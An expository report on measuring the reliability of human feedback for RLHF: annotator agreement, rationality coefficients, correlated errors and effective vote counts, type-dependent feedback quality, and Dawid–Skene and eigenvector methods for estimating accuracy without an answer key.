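# Estimating the quality of human feedback when annotators and feedback items are not independent

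## Feedback quality and the assumption that errors are independent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a scoring rule a programmer wrote in advance. Developers use it mainly to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and also to train agents on control tasks such as steering a simulated robot. It suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to define.

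Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps. People give feedback on examples of the system's output. Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts how favourably people would judge an output. Finally, they adjust the system so that its outputs score well on the reward model. Before these steps, language models usually learn to copy answers that people wrote, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The last step then penalises the model for straying too far from that starting point, which leaves it less room to exploit flaws in the reward model.

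The most common form of feedback is a comparison, in which an annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises six types: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, descriptions that attach a value to some feature of a situation or action, and preferences between such descriptions. An annotator has to be able to do a task to demonstrate it, but only has to watch it to compare attempts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, but each conveys little information, so developers need a lot of them. A feedback item is one judgment by one annotator, whatever its type. The annotator may be a crowd worker, an expert or another language model acting as judge.

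### Judging annotators without an answer key

An annotator's reliability, meaning how closely their feedback tracks the true label or the intended reward, is hard to measure because developers have little reason to pay for annotation when they already know the right answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the two usual ways around this. Designers can label some items themselves and test annotators against these "gold" labels, or check how well annotators agree with one another. Gold labels take expert time and cover only the items that somebody has labelled. Checking agreement takes less expert time, and most methods for estimating reliability without gold labels rely on agreement in some form.

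Agreement in RLHF is moderate. The survey reports that on one text-summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other in 73% of comparisons and with the hired annotators in 77%. On a later project that trained models to follow instructions, annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, even after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found agreement statistics missing from the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. Public data often cannot fill this gap. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two annotators rate the same item in the PRISM dataset, and that HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores with no annotator identities.

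There may also be no true label. Coyne points out that agreement indicates accuracy only when annotators are aiming for a common standard. If their job is to represent the varied views of a population, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some responses express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The estimators below depend on the assumption that a true label or true reward exists, even though nobody observes it.

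### Accuracy and the rationality coefficient

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the simplest measure of reliability is accuracy, the share of items that an annotator gets right. A confusion matrix is more informative because it gives the probability of each response for each true answer, which separates kinds of mistake that accuracy lumps together. Accuracy also depends on the mix of items, even when the annotator's error rates stay the same. For example, an annotator who catches 70% of harmful outputs and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones has an accuracy of 92.5% when one-tenth of the outputs are harmful, but 82.5% when half are.

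Comparisons call for something else, because a mistake between two nearly equal answers means less than a mistake between a good one and a terrible one. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each option a reward, r, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly the annotator's choices follow the rewards. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random. If the rewards differ by 1, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several types of feedback, uses β to represent the estimated quality of a choice and therefore of the feedback.

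β has an awkward property. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix its absolute size. (They cannot fix the absolute level of the rewards either, since adding a constant to all of them changes no difference.) *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gets round this with a calibration task whose reward the experimenters know, which the survey considers infeasible for most real tasks. What remains available is a relative measure. If two annotators judge by the same rewards, the ratio of their coefficients does show up in the data.

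Many systems use one fixed β for everyone instead of estimating it. The calibration experiments suggest that this is especially risky when β is set too high, because the learner then treats noise as firm preference and estimates the reward much less accurately. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from item to item with the expected reliability of the feedback, so that doubtful judgments count for less.

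### Two reasons why annotators agree

Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is correct with probability a whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². At 75% accuracy, they agree 62.5% of the time. If the summarisation comparisons had right answers and the researchers erred independently, their 73% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 84%. Under these assumptions, agreement is evidence of reliability because the correct answer is the only thing that influences both annotators.

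The formal name for the condition is conditional independence: given the true answer, one annotator's response says nothing more about another's. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, write it as a product. For M annotators with responses y₁ to y_M and true label y,

P(y₁, …, y_M | y) = P(y₁ | y) × … × P(y_M | y).

The responses still correlate across a dataset because they all depend on y. The condition rules out only the correlation that remains once y is fixed. It is the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, which much later work on crowdsourced labels builds on, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that plain majority voting also relies on it implicitly.

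Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of reliability. A method that assumes conditional independence cannot detect this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that such a method counts every agreeing vote as separate evidence, even when the voters are language models that share much of their training data. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels that humans and AI systems produce, therefore considers both a correct label and a shared bias as explanations for an observed agreement, and updates the two together as new judgments arrive.

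A common cause can lead annotators to make the same mistakes even if they never copy or talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give the example of jurors in a hot room, who all judge a little worse because of the heat. In annotation, the common cause can be the instructions. Casper and colleagues mention instructions that lead annotators as a group to prefer evasive answers. Differences in item difficulty can also correlate errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of automatic answer-checkers, points out that pooling easy and hard questions makes errors correlate even if the checker errs independently on each question.

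Suppose annotators are wrong 10% of the time when fresh and 40% of the time when tired, and make half their judgments in each state. Their average error rate is 25%. If errors were independent, two judgments would both be wrong in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases. But if both judgments come from the same state, for example because two people make them at the same point in a shared shift, both are wrong in 1% of cases when fresh (0.1 × 0.1) and 16% when tired (0.4 × 0.4), an average of 8.5%. That is 2.25 percentage points more than under independence. Dividing this difference by the variance of a single error, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, gives a correlation of 0.12 between the two errors.

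This has only a small effect with two votes. The pair now agrees 67% of the time instead of 62.5%, and anyone who put 67% into the formula above would estimate the annotators' accuracy at 79% when it is 75%. The error grows with the number of annotators. If ten annotators are unanimous on a question with two equally likely answers, assuming independence gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 that they are right. If all ten share a state, the real odds are about 3,400 to 1.

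Within each state, the errors in this example are independent. They are correlated only when the model leaves the state out, so a developer who recorded who was tired could remove the correlation by giving each state its own error rate. Dietrich and Spiekermann take the same approach more generally, conditioning on every common cause as well as on the truth. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to assume people are right more often than wrong. That assumption is plausible on average over all circumstances, but it may be false within one particular set of circumstances, such as a case with badly misleading evidence. Developers also rarely know all the causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for distortions caused by changes in annotators' condition while they work, including changes that affect many annotators together.

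### The effective number of votes

A common summary of all this is the number of independent annotators who would be worth as much as a given correlated group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent in the aggregate to a smaller set of independent ones. The usual formula goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. If k judgments have errors of equal variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (s²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to s²/n, the variance for n independent judgments, and solving for n gives

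n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Ten judgments from the same state, with ρ = 0.12, are equivalent to 10/2.08, or about 4.8, independent judgments. Adding annotators helps less and less, since this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 8.3. Kohli (2026) applies the formula to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and notes that the formula assumes all pairs are about equally correlated.

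The formula gives the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Nine same-state judgments count as 4.6 effective votes, but their majority is wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for five independent annotators with the same average error rate. In contrast, 101 same-state judgments count as only 7.8 effective votes, but their majority is wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 7% for seven independent annotators. Even tired annotators are right more often than not, so the majority of a large enough group of them is still right.

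*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that, as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. In the example, that probability is zero. If the tired annotators were wrong 60% of the time, the majority of a very large group would be wrong in half of all cases, while a single annotator would be wrong in only 35%.

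An effective count also depends on what one is averaging. Kish's measure is a ratio of variances, and according to a United Nations text on survey design, it differs from one estimate to another within the same survey. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found the same with a panel of 32 language models on three tasks. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels when matched on how well it reproduced the spread of human answers, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when matched on the diversity of its errors. Saying that a panel holds "three effective votes" therefore means little without specifying the quantity that the three refers to.

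### Where dependence arises

In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, as Casper and colleagues set it out, each feedback item is a function of one human, one example and random noise. They consider this wrong in several respects and offer a fuller version in which the humans vary and each judgment also depends on its context. Most of the dependence between judgments comes from context.

Some of the dependence is between the errors of annotators who judge the same item. They may have read the same instructions or believed the same confident-sounding falsehood, and language-model judges may share training data. The effective-votes formula is most often used to measure this kind of dependence.

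Items can also depend on each other through a shared annotator or a shared reward. An annotator who misreads the guidelines may repeat the mistake across items. A shared reward is more useful because it makes the correct answer to one comparison depend on the correct answers to others. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. An annotator who keeps preferring C to A is probably unreliable, and a developer can detect this without gold labels if the other judgments are sound.

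The remaining dependence is between earlier queries and later answers. The survey lists several causes: people get better at the task, their preferences shift as they work, they anchor on what they have just seen, and they tire. When an annotator trains an agent live, each piece of feedback also changes the agent's behaviour, and therefore what the annotator judges next.

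## RLHF-Blender and quality that varies with the type of feedback

Some of the context behind a judgment is easy to record, because a developer usually knows what type of feedback the annotator gave, on which task, and how far training had got. *RLHF-Blender*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yannick Metz and colleagues, argues that taking this context into account would improve estimates of feedback quality. The same approach worked for the tired annotators.

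### Six influences on quality

The paper lists six "dependencies", which are things that the quality of feedback may depend on. One is the type of feedback, since people may be better at comparing than at rating. Another is the task, for example how complex it is and how many different good solutions it has. A third is the agent's progress, because judging a beginner is different from judging an agent that has nearly finished training. Metz and colleagues think user studies can separate these influences, presumably because an experimenter can choose the type, the task and the stage of training.

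RLHF-Blender describes the other influences as only partly measurable: the annotator's personality (such as directness or tolerance for frustration), their knowledge, and the mental effort the feedback demands. Each is hard to separate from the rest. An expert finds a hard task less tiring than a novice does, so a difference between them could come from knowledge, effort, or both.

To make such analysis possible, the system stores every feedback item in a common format, so the same dataset can include a rating of a whole game and a correction of a single move. Each record contains the behaviour that the feedback refers to, whether the feedback concerns a particular instance or a general feature, and whether it evaluates, instructs or describes. It also contains metadata such as a timestamp and a user identity. An analyst can use the user identities to check a person's ratings against their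 comparisons, and the timestamps to compare early judgments with late ones.

The format assumes conditional independence in one place, where it allows a joint rating of several behaviours to be split into separate ratings. That assumption is doubtful if the annotator rated the behaviours relative to one another.

What the paper offers is a research tool and a programme of studies. It contains no estimator, and the team had not yet run a large user study. The nearest thing to a model is a suggestion that β, the rationality coefficient, could be a weighted sum:

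β = α_type β_type + α_task β_task + α_progress β_progress + …

Metz and colleagues do not fit this formula, and doing so would be hard. They propose estimating each term by holding one factor fixed and averaging over the others, but concede that this is generally infeasible. Five types of feedback, four tasks and three stages of training already make 60 combinations, before accounting for differences between people. A sum also cannot represent interactions between factors, such as an interface that makes demonstrations difficult on only one task. And β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so values from different tasks cannot simply be added unless the tasks share a scale.

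*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, surveys 141 papers and identifies seven qualities of good feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness (how well the system captures the feedback and its uncertainty), context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Only some of these are reliability in the sense used here. Precision means giving the same answer when the same question comes up again, so developers can measure it by repeating queries. Unbiasedness means freedom from systematic error, and measuring it requires a reference set with known answers. An annotator who makes the same mistake every time is perfectly precise but biased. Both random slips and a consistent bias can lower β, so β alone doesn't distinguish between them.

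Context independence is the quality closest to the subject of this report. Metz and colleagues consider whether feedback depends on the task, the user, the interface, the agent's current behaviour and the annotator's earlier feedback. Their untested hypothesis is that comparisons of observed behaviour are among the most consistent forms of feedback and that demonstrations vary more, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast range of possible actions.

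### A separate coefficient for each type

*RLHF-Blender* cites the calibration experiments mentioned earlier as evidence that quality varies with the type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, who first posted those experiments in 2022 as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit separate values of β to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

This works because all three can be described as choices. If a person chooses c from a set of options C, the model is

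P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C.

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When someone stops an agent, the options are all the moments when they could have stopped it. In a demonstration, the person chooses an action at every step, and the model uses each action's long-run value instead of its reward.

Experimenters fit β by telling people what reward to aim for, collecting their feedback, and finding the β that makes those choices most probable. Suppose every calibration question compares two options whose rewards differ by 1. If an annotator gets a share p right, the estimated β is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1 for 73% correct and 2.2 for 90%. A perfect score gives an infinite estimate, which is more likely with few questions. Someone whose true β is 1 will get all five questions right about one time in five, but all 20 right only about once in 500.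 Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration items per feedback type in their simulations, five for each of four known rewards.

Setting β too high makes a learner treat a noisy choice as strong evidence. For a reward difference of 1, β = 1 predicts that the annotator will pick the better option 73% of the time, and β = 5 predicts 99%. Suppose a learner starts with equal odds that A beats B by 1 or that B beats A by 1. If the annotator picks A, the odds in favour of A become 2.7 to 1 under β = 1 and 148 to 1 under β = 5.

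The damage can be worse when a learner combines types of feedback. Suppose four comparisons with β = 1 favour A, while one step of a clumsy demonstration, with a true β of 0.5, favours B by the same margin. The correct odds are 33 to 1 for A. A learner that assumes β = 5 for the demonstration lets that one step outweigh the four more reliable comparisons and gets odds of 2.7 to 1 for B.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cruder safeguard as an alternative to β. The learner assumes that the annotator follows the usual model 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. A single comparison can then shift the odds by at most a factor of 19, however large the apparent difference in reward.

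### Why overestimating rationality is worse

Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares. An agent moved towards a goal in one corner, and the unknown reward assigned a value to each of four colours. After calibration, the learner inferred a new reward from five new feedback items. The main measure was regret, which is 0 if an agent that follows the inferred reward does as well as one that follows the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than chance.

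When the simulated person was very noisy, a learner that fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Assuming β = 1 did little harm when the simulated person was more rational than that value implies.

The paper gives a mathematical reason for this asymmetry. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the learner assumes. But if they make a mistake, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises. For a choice whose reward is 1 lower than the best option's, this probability is at most 37% at β = 1 and at most 0.7% at β = 5. A learner with a high β therefore nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake.

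Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β when a good estimate is unavailable. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method of learning from demonstrations. With little data, that method did best when it assumed less rationality than the demonstrator had. But at β = 0 the learner ignores the feedback altogether, and underestimating β did worsen results when Ghosal and colleagues measured error in the reward values instead of regret. The two measures can differ because a reward function with inaccurate values can still lead to the right behaviour.

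Real people also make systematic mistakes, which β does not describe. The team simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, paid too much attention to extreme moments, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β helped with the first two types. For a demonstrator with both of these biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a learner with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β made no clear difference for optimistic demonstrators.

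### When a comparison tells the learner more

In the grid simulations, a demonstration was more informative than a comparison only when the simulated person was fairly rational. At low values of β, the learner got more information from the best available comparison than from a demonstration. This happened even though β was the same for both and a person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible course of action, not just two.

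Many possible demonstrations reveal little about the reward, and a noisy demonstrator often gives one of them. A well-chosen comparison can be more informative because it leaves those options out. It can still fail if the learner asks about the wrong thing. In a toy example in the paper's appendix, the reward could vary along several dimensions and each comparison tested only one, so whether demonstrations or comparisons were better depended on the number of dimensions as well as on β.

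β therefore also affects which questions a learner should ask. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Using these values to select questions was particularly important, because a learner that assumed β = 1 for every type underrated the comparisons. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every type, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations even with the wrong β, so the right β mattered more for interpreting them than for selecting questions. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, though common, is not a safe rule.

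### Seven people on a grid

The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave 50 feedback items: five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The grid ran at six steps a second, and if the participant did not press a key in time, the agent kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

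For each participant and reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four rewards and then tried to infer the fifth. Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The clearest gain came when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001).

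This is decent evidence that β = 1 is a poor default when one type of feedback is much harder to give than another, but weaker evidence about types of feedback in general. The difficulty came from the interface, and a slower grid might have made the demonstrations nearly as good as the comparisons. Everyone also did all 25 demonstrations before any of the comparisons, so practice may account for some of the difference. The only baseline was β = 1. Nobody tested a single β fitted to each person's demonstrations and comparisons together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from separating the types and how much from fitting β at all.

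The published error bars treat 35 trials as independent, but the trials came from seven people who each completed five. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 35 trials would count as about 16 independent trials under the effective-number formula. The p-values are probably too small if the significance tests also assume independence.

### Combining several types

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests its six types in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and driving tasks. All of the feedback was simulated. The researchers derived ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward, and took demonstrations and corrections from agents they had already trained. (Readers who consult the paper should know that in its noise experiments, β stands for the amount of noise, so a higher value means worse feedback.)

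Descriptions and preferences between descriptions were generally the most effective types of feedback, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions also remained effective when the researchers added noise. But people would struggle to supply the descriptions that the researchers simulated, because each dataset had 10,000 of them and each one gave the average true reward for a cluster of similar situations.

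The team trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback and averaged their predictions, either equally or with less weight on uncertain models. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single type, but on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it was no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments in a simpler version of HalfCheetah suggest that weak types of feedback are one reason. Every pair without corrections, the weakest type there, beat both of its members, and adding corrections tended to make a combination worse. Weighting by uncertainty may not solve this, since a reward model trained on consistently wrong feedback can still have low uncertainty.

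A later paper by an overlapping team does better by fitting one reward to everything at once. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals each their own probability model and multiply the results:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R).

On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is what an agent achieves with the true reward, this method scored 100 on one grid task, while averaging separate reward models scored 55. Using more types of feedback did not always help. In a spacecraft-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 116, while all four types together scored 94.

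Baur and colleagues also tested learners that underestimate the noise by assuming too high a β. The combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the error concerned comparisons, but only 38% on one grid and 50% on another when it concerned demonstrations. So the advice against overestimating rationality seems to matter most for demonstrations, at least in these small tasks.

The multiplication in the formula again assumes conditional independence, this time between types of feedback. This is reasonable if the mistakes in someone's demonstrations are unrelated to the mistakes in their comparisons. But if the person has misunderstood the task, both will be wrong in the same way, and the method will count the misunderstanding twice. The experiments could not reveal this because the feedback was simulated.

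That is a common limitation. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms with human participants other than themselves. In the paper's own experiments, human participants often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar rewards, but the simulated raters did not.

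### What calibration costs

Fitting β this way requires a task with a known reward. On a coloured grid, a researcher can say that red squares are worth more than blue ones, but it is much less clear how to define a reward for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. A developer could ask annotators to prefer shorter answers and see how well they comply, but people may be better or worse at following a stated rule than at judging quality. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they chose the method for simplicity, to find out whether a good β matters. They suggest that one could instead fit β while averaging over the possible rewards.

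That runs into the scale problem, since feedback alone cannot separate a large β from large rewards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward and a varying rationality level together, and must fix one part of the rationality function in advance to tell them apart. The ratio of the coefficients may be enough to weigh feedback types against each other. As with two annotators, the data determine this ratio for comparisons and emergency stops without calibration, provided both types express the same reward.

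Another option is to vary β by judgment instead of by type. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this with a language model that estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias. This made the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers, though the researchers had generated the biased labels themselves, by default three for every correct one. The method also still relies on an answer key, because they tuned it on validation questions with known answers.

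Even a good calibration may not last or transfer. In the user study, the fitted β carried over to a reward that the learner had not seen, but the grid, the interface and the person were the same. This is little evidence that β would carry over from grids to driving, or from summaries to medical advice. In the simulations, the best-fitting β was stable across rewards for short-sighted demonstrators but varied more for optimistic ones, so whether a value transfers depends partly on the kind of mistakes people make.

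*RLHF-Blender* proposes calibrating repeatedly during training, either by mixing in items with a known reward or by asking about the same items again. Repeated questions are easier to prepare because they need no answer key, but they measure only consistency, so an annotator who has misread the instructions will still pass.

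## Estimating reliability from agreement in Dawid–Skene and Crowd-PrefRL

Agreement between different annotators is more useful than repeating questions to the same annotator. If the annotators' errors are independent, their agreement is enough to estimate each annotator's accuracy, even when some are more accurate than others.

### Three annotators and no answer key

Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions, with yes coded as +1 and no as −1. Half of the true answers are +1, and annotator i is correct with probability p_i whichever answer is true. Let a_i = 2p_i − 1, so an annotator who flips a coin has a_i = 0 and a perfect annotator has a_i = 1.

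The product of two annotators' labels on an item is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The average of this product, E_ij, is therefore the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Computing E_ij requires only the labels.

To see what E_ij reveals, multiply each label by the true answer y. The result is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when they are wrong, so its average is a_i. Doing this for both annotators brings in y twice, and since y² = 1 it cancels out of the product. If the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

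E_ij = a_i a_j.

One pair of annotators is not enough to find the accuracies. A product of 0.16 could come from two annotators with 70% accuracy (0.4 × 0.4) or from one with 60% and one with 90% (0.2 × 0.8). A third annotator supplies two more products, and then

a_1² = E_12 E_13 / E_23,

with matching formulas for the others.

If three annotators have accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80%, and their errors are independent, the first two agree on 58% of two-choice items, and each of them agrees with the third on 62%. A researcher who knows only these agreement rates can double each one and subtract 1 to get the products 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24. The formula then gives 0.16 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.16 for each of the first two annotators and 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.16 = 0.36 for the third. The square roots are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Adding 1 to each and halving the result gives the correct accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80%.

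The negative square roots fit the agreement rates equally well, and they would mean accuracies of 30%, 30% and 20%. To rule them out, the researcher has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

Walter and Irwig, who reviewed such methods for medical research, likewise found that three observers are enough to estimate every error rate without extra constraints, but fewer are not. They also warn that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the estimated error rates of the other observers.

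Accuracy estimates are less precise without an answer key. With 1,000 shared items, the standard error for each 70% annotator in the example is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the researcher knew the answers. For the 80% annotator, it is 3.5 points instead of 1.3. Dependence can cause larger errors. If the second annotator copied the first, the formula would put both at 100% accuracy and the 80% annotator at 62%.

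### The Dawid–Skene model

Many tasks have more than two possible answers, and annotators may confuse some of them more often than others. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard model for this situation in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on errors in patient records and wanted to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knew the patient's true response.

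Their clinical data came from five anaesthetists, who rated the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. According to R Documentation's *Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery*, the anaesthetists based their ratings on a standard form completed for each patient. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once, for a total of 315 ratings. Since they all read the same forms, an error on a form could mislead all five without showing up as disagreement.

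The model gives each annotator m a confusion matrix A_m, with an entry A_m(r | k) for each response r and true label k. It also includes d(k), the share of items whose true label is k. If y_nm is annotator m's response to item n, the probability of the whole dataset is

L = ∏_n Σ_k d(k) ∏_m A_m(y_nm | k).

The product over annotators comes from assuming that their responses are independent given the true label. Because the true label is hidden, the formula sums the probability of the responses over each possible label k. If an annotator rates an item more than once, each rating contributes its own factor. This treats the repeated ratings as independent given the true label, which is questionable for the first anaesthetist, who may have misread a form in the same way each time.

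Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of d and A that maximise L. Doing this directly is often intractable, so Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps.

The E-step takes the current estimates of d and A as correct and computes the probability of each label for each item:

q_n(k) = d(k) ∏_m A_m(y_nm | k) / Σ_j d(j) ∏_m A_m(y_nm | j).

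The M-step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates the confusion matrices and label shares by counting:

A_m(r | k) = Σ_n q_n(k) 1[y_nm = r] / Σ_n q_n(k), and d(k) = (1/N) Σ_n q_n(k).

Here 1[y_nm = r] is 1 if the annotator gave response r and 0 otherwise, N is the number of items, and the sums for A_m cover only the items that annotator m labelled.

Suppose the three annotators from the example have current estimated accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80%. On one item, the first two answer +1 and the third answers −1. The odds in favour of +1 are (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8), or 1.36 to 1, so q is 0.58 for +1 and 0.42 for −1. In the M-step, this item counts as 0.58 of a correct answer for each of the first two annotators and 0.42 for the third. If the third annotator's estimated accuracy were 90%, their answer would outweigh the other two, with odds of 1.65 to 1 in favour of −1.

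### Where the estimates go wrong

Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure way" of reaching maximum likelihood estimates. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that EM guarantees only a local optimum, so a bad starting guess can lead to a bad answer. The category names are also arbitrary, because swapping "healthy" and "unwell" throughout the hidden labels and confusion matrices leaves the likelihood L unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as the sign of the square root.

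Small datasets are also a problem because the model has many parameters. With four categories, each confusion matrix has 12 free entries, so five anaesthetists need 60. Adding three for the label shares gives 63 unknowns to estimate from 315 ratings. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes an R package for such data, reports that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in the original 1979 results. A probability of exactly 0 lets a single response rule out a label, however many other annotators chose it.

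The usual remedy is a prior, which pulls the estimates towards plausible values. The user guide for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, suggests a prior with an average accuracy of 10/13, or about 77%, when there are four categories. This prior also makes the swapped solution less likely, because it gives more weight to annotators being right more often than wrong. With flat priors, optimising the model gives the same answer as EM.

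A simpler option is the "one-coin" model that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, which gives each annotator a single accuracy and spreads their errors evenly over the wrong answers. It would have eight unknowns for the anaesthetists. The model is crude for medical ratings but reasonable for comparisons, provided the developer randomises which output comes first and the annotator doesn't favour a position.

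Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that if the Dawid–Skene model is correct, a modified EM algorithm attains the best possible exponent in its convergence rate. There is also some evidence that estimating reliability properly makes the resulting labels more accurate. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated people checking product labels and found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels markedly better than majority vote. A simpler scheme, which kept a running reliability score for each annotator and added up the weighted votes, barely improved on majority vote.

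But the model ignores differences in difficulty between items. Suppose half of the items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and annotators are 60% accurate on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 80%, so the average product would be 0.36 if their errors were independent. The actual average is 0.52 (1 on the easy items and 0.04 on the hard ones), so the three-annotator formula overestimates their accuracy as 86%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) finds that Dawid–Skene fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, and adds a difficulty term for each item.

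### Ranking a whole crowd at once

The three-annotator formula needs no starting guess, so it avoids EM's main weakness. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to any number of annotators answering yes-or-no questions.

They measure reliability by balanced accuracy, the average of an annotator's accuracy on +1 items and on −1 items. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't depend on the mix of items. Let a_i now be twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and let b be the share of +1 items minus the share of −1 items. If errors are independent, the covariance between two annotators' labels is

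q_ij = (1 − b²) a_i a_j.

Covariance is the average product of two annotators' labels after subtracting each annotator's average label. The subtraction keeps annotators from looking reliable just because they all say "harmless" most of the time.

For the three annotators in the example, b = 0 and the covariances are again 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24. These are the off-diagonal entries of a matrix with one row and one column per annotator and a_i² on the diagonal. Its rows are (0.16, 0.16, 0.24), (0.16, 0.16, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.24, 0.36). Every row is a multiple of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so the matrix has rank one. This vector is also the matrix's leading eigenvector, up to scale, and sorting its entries ranks the annotators.

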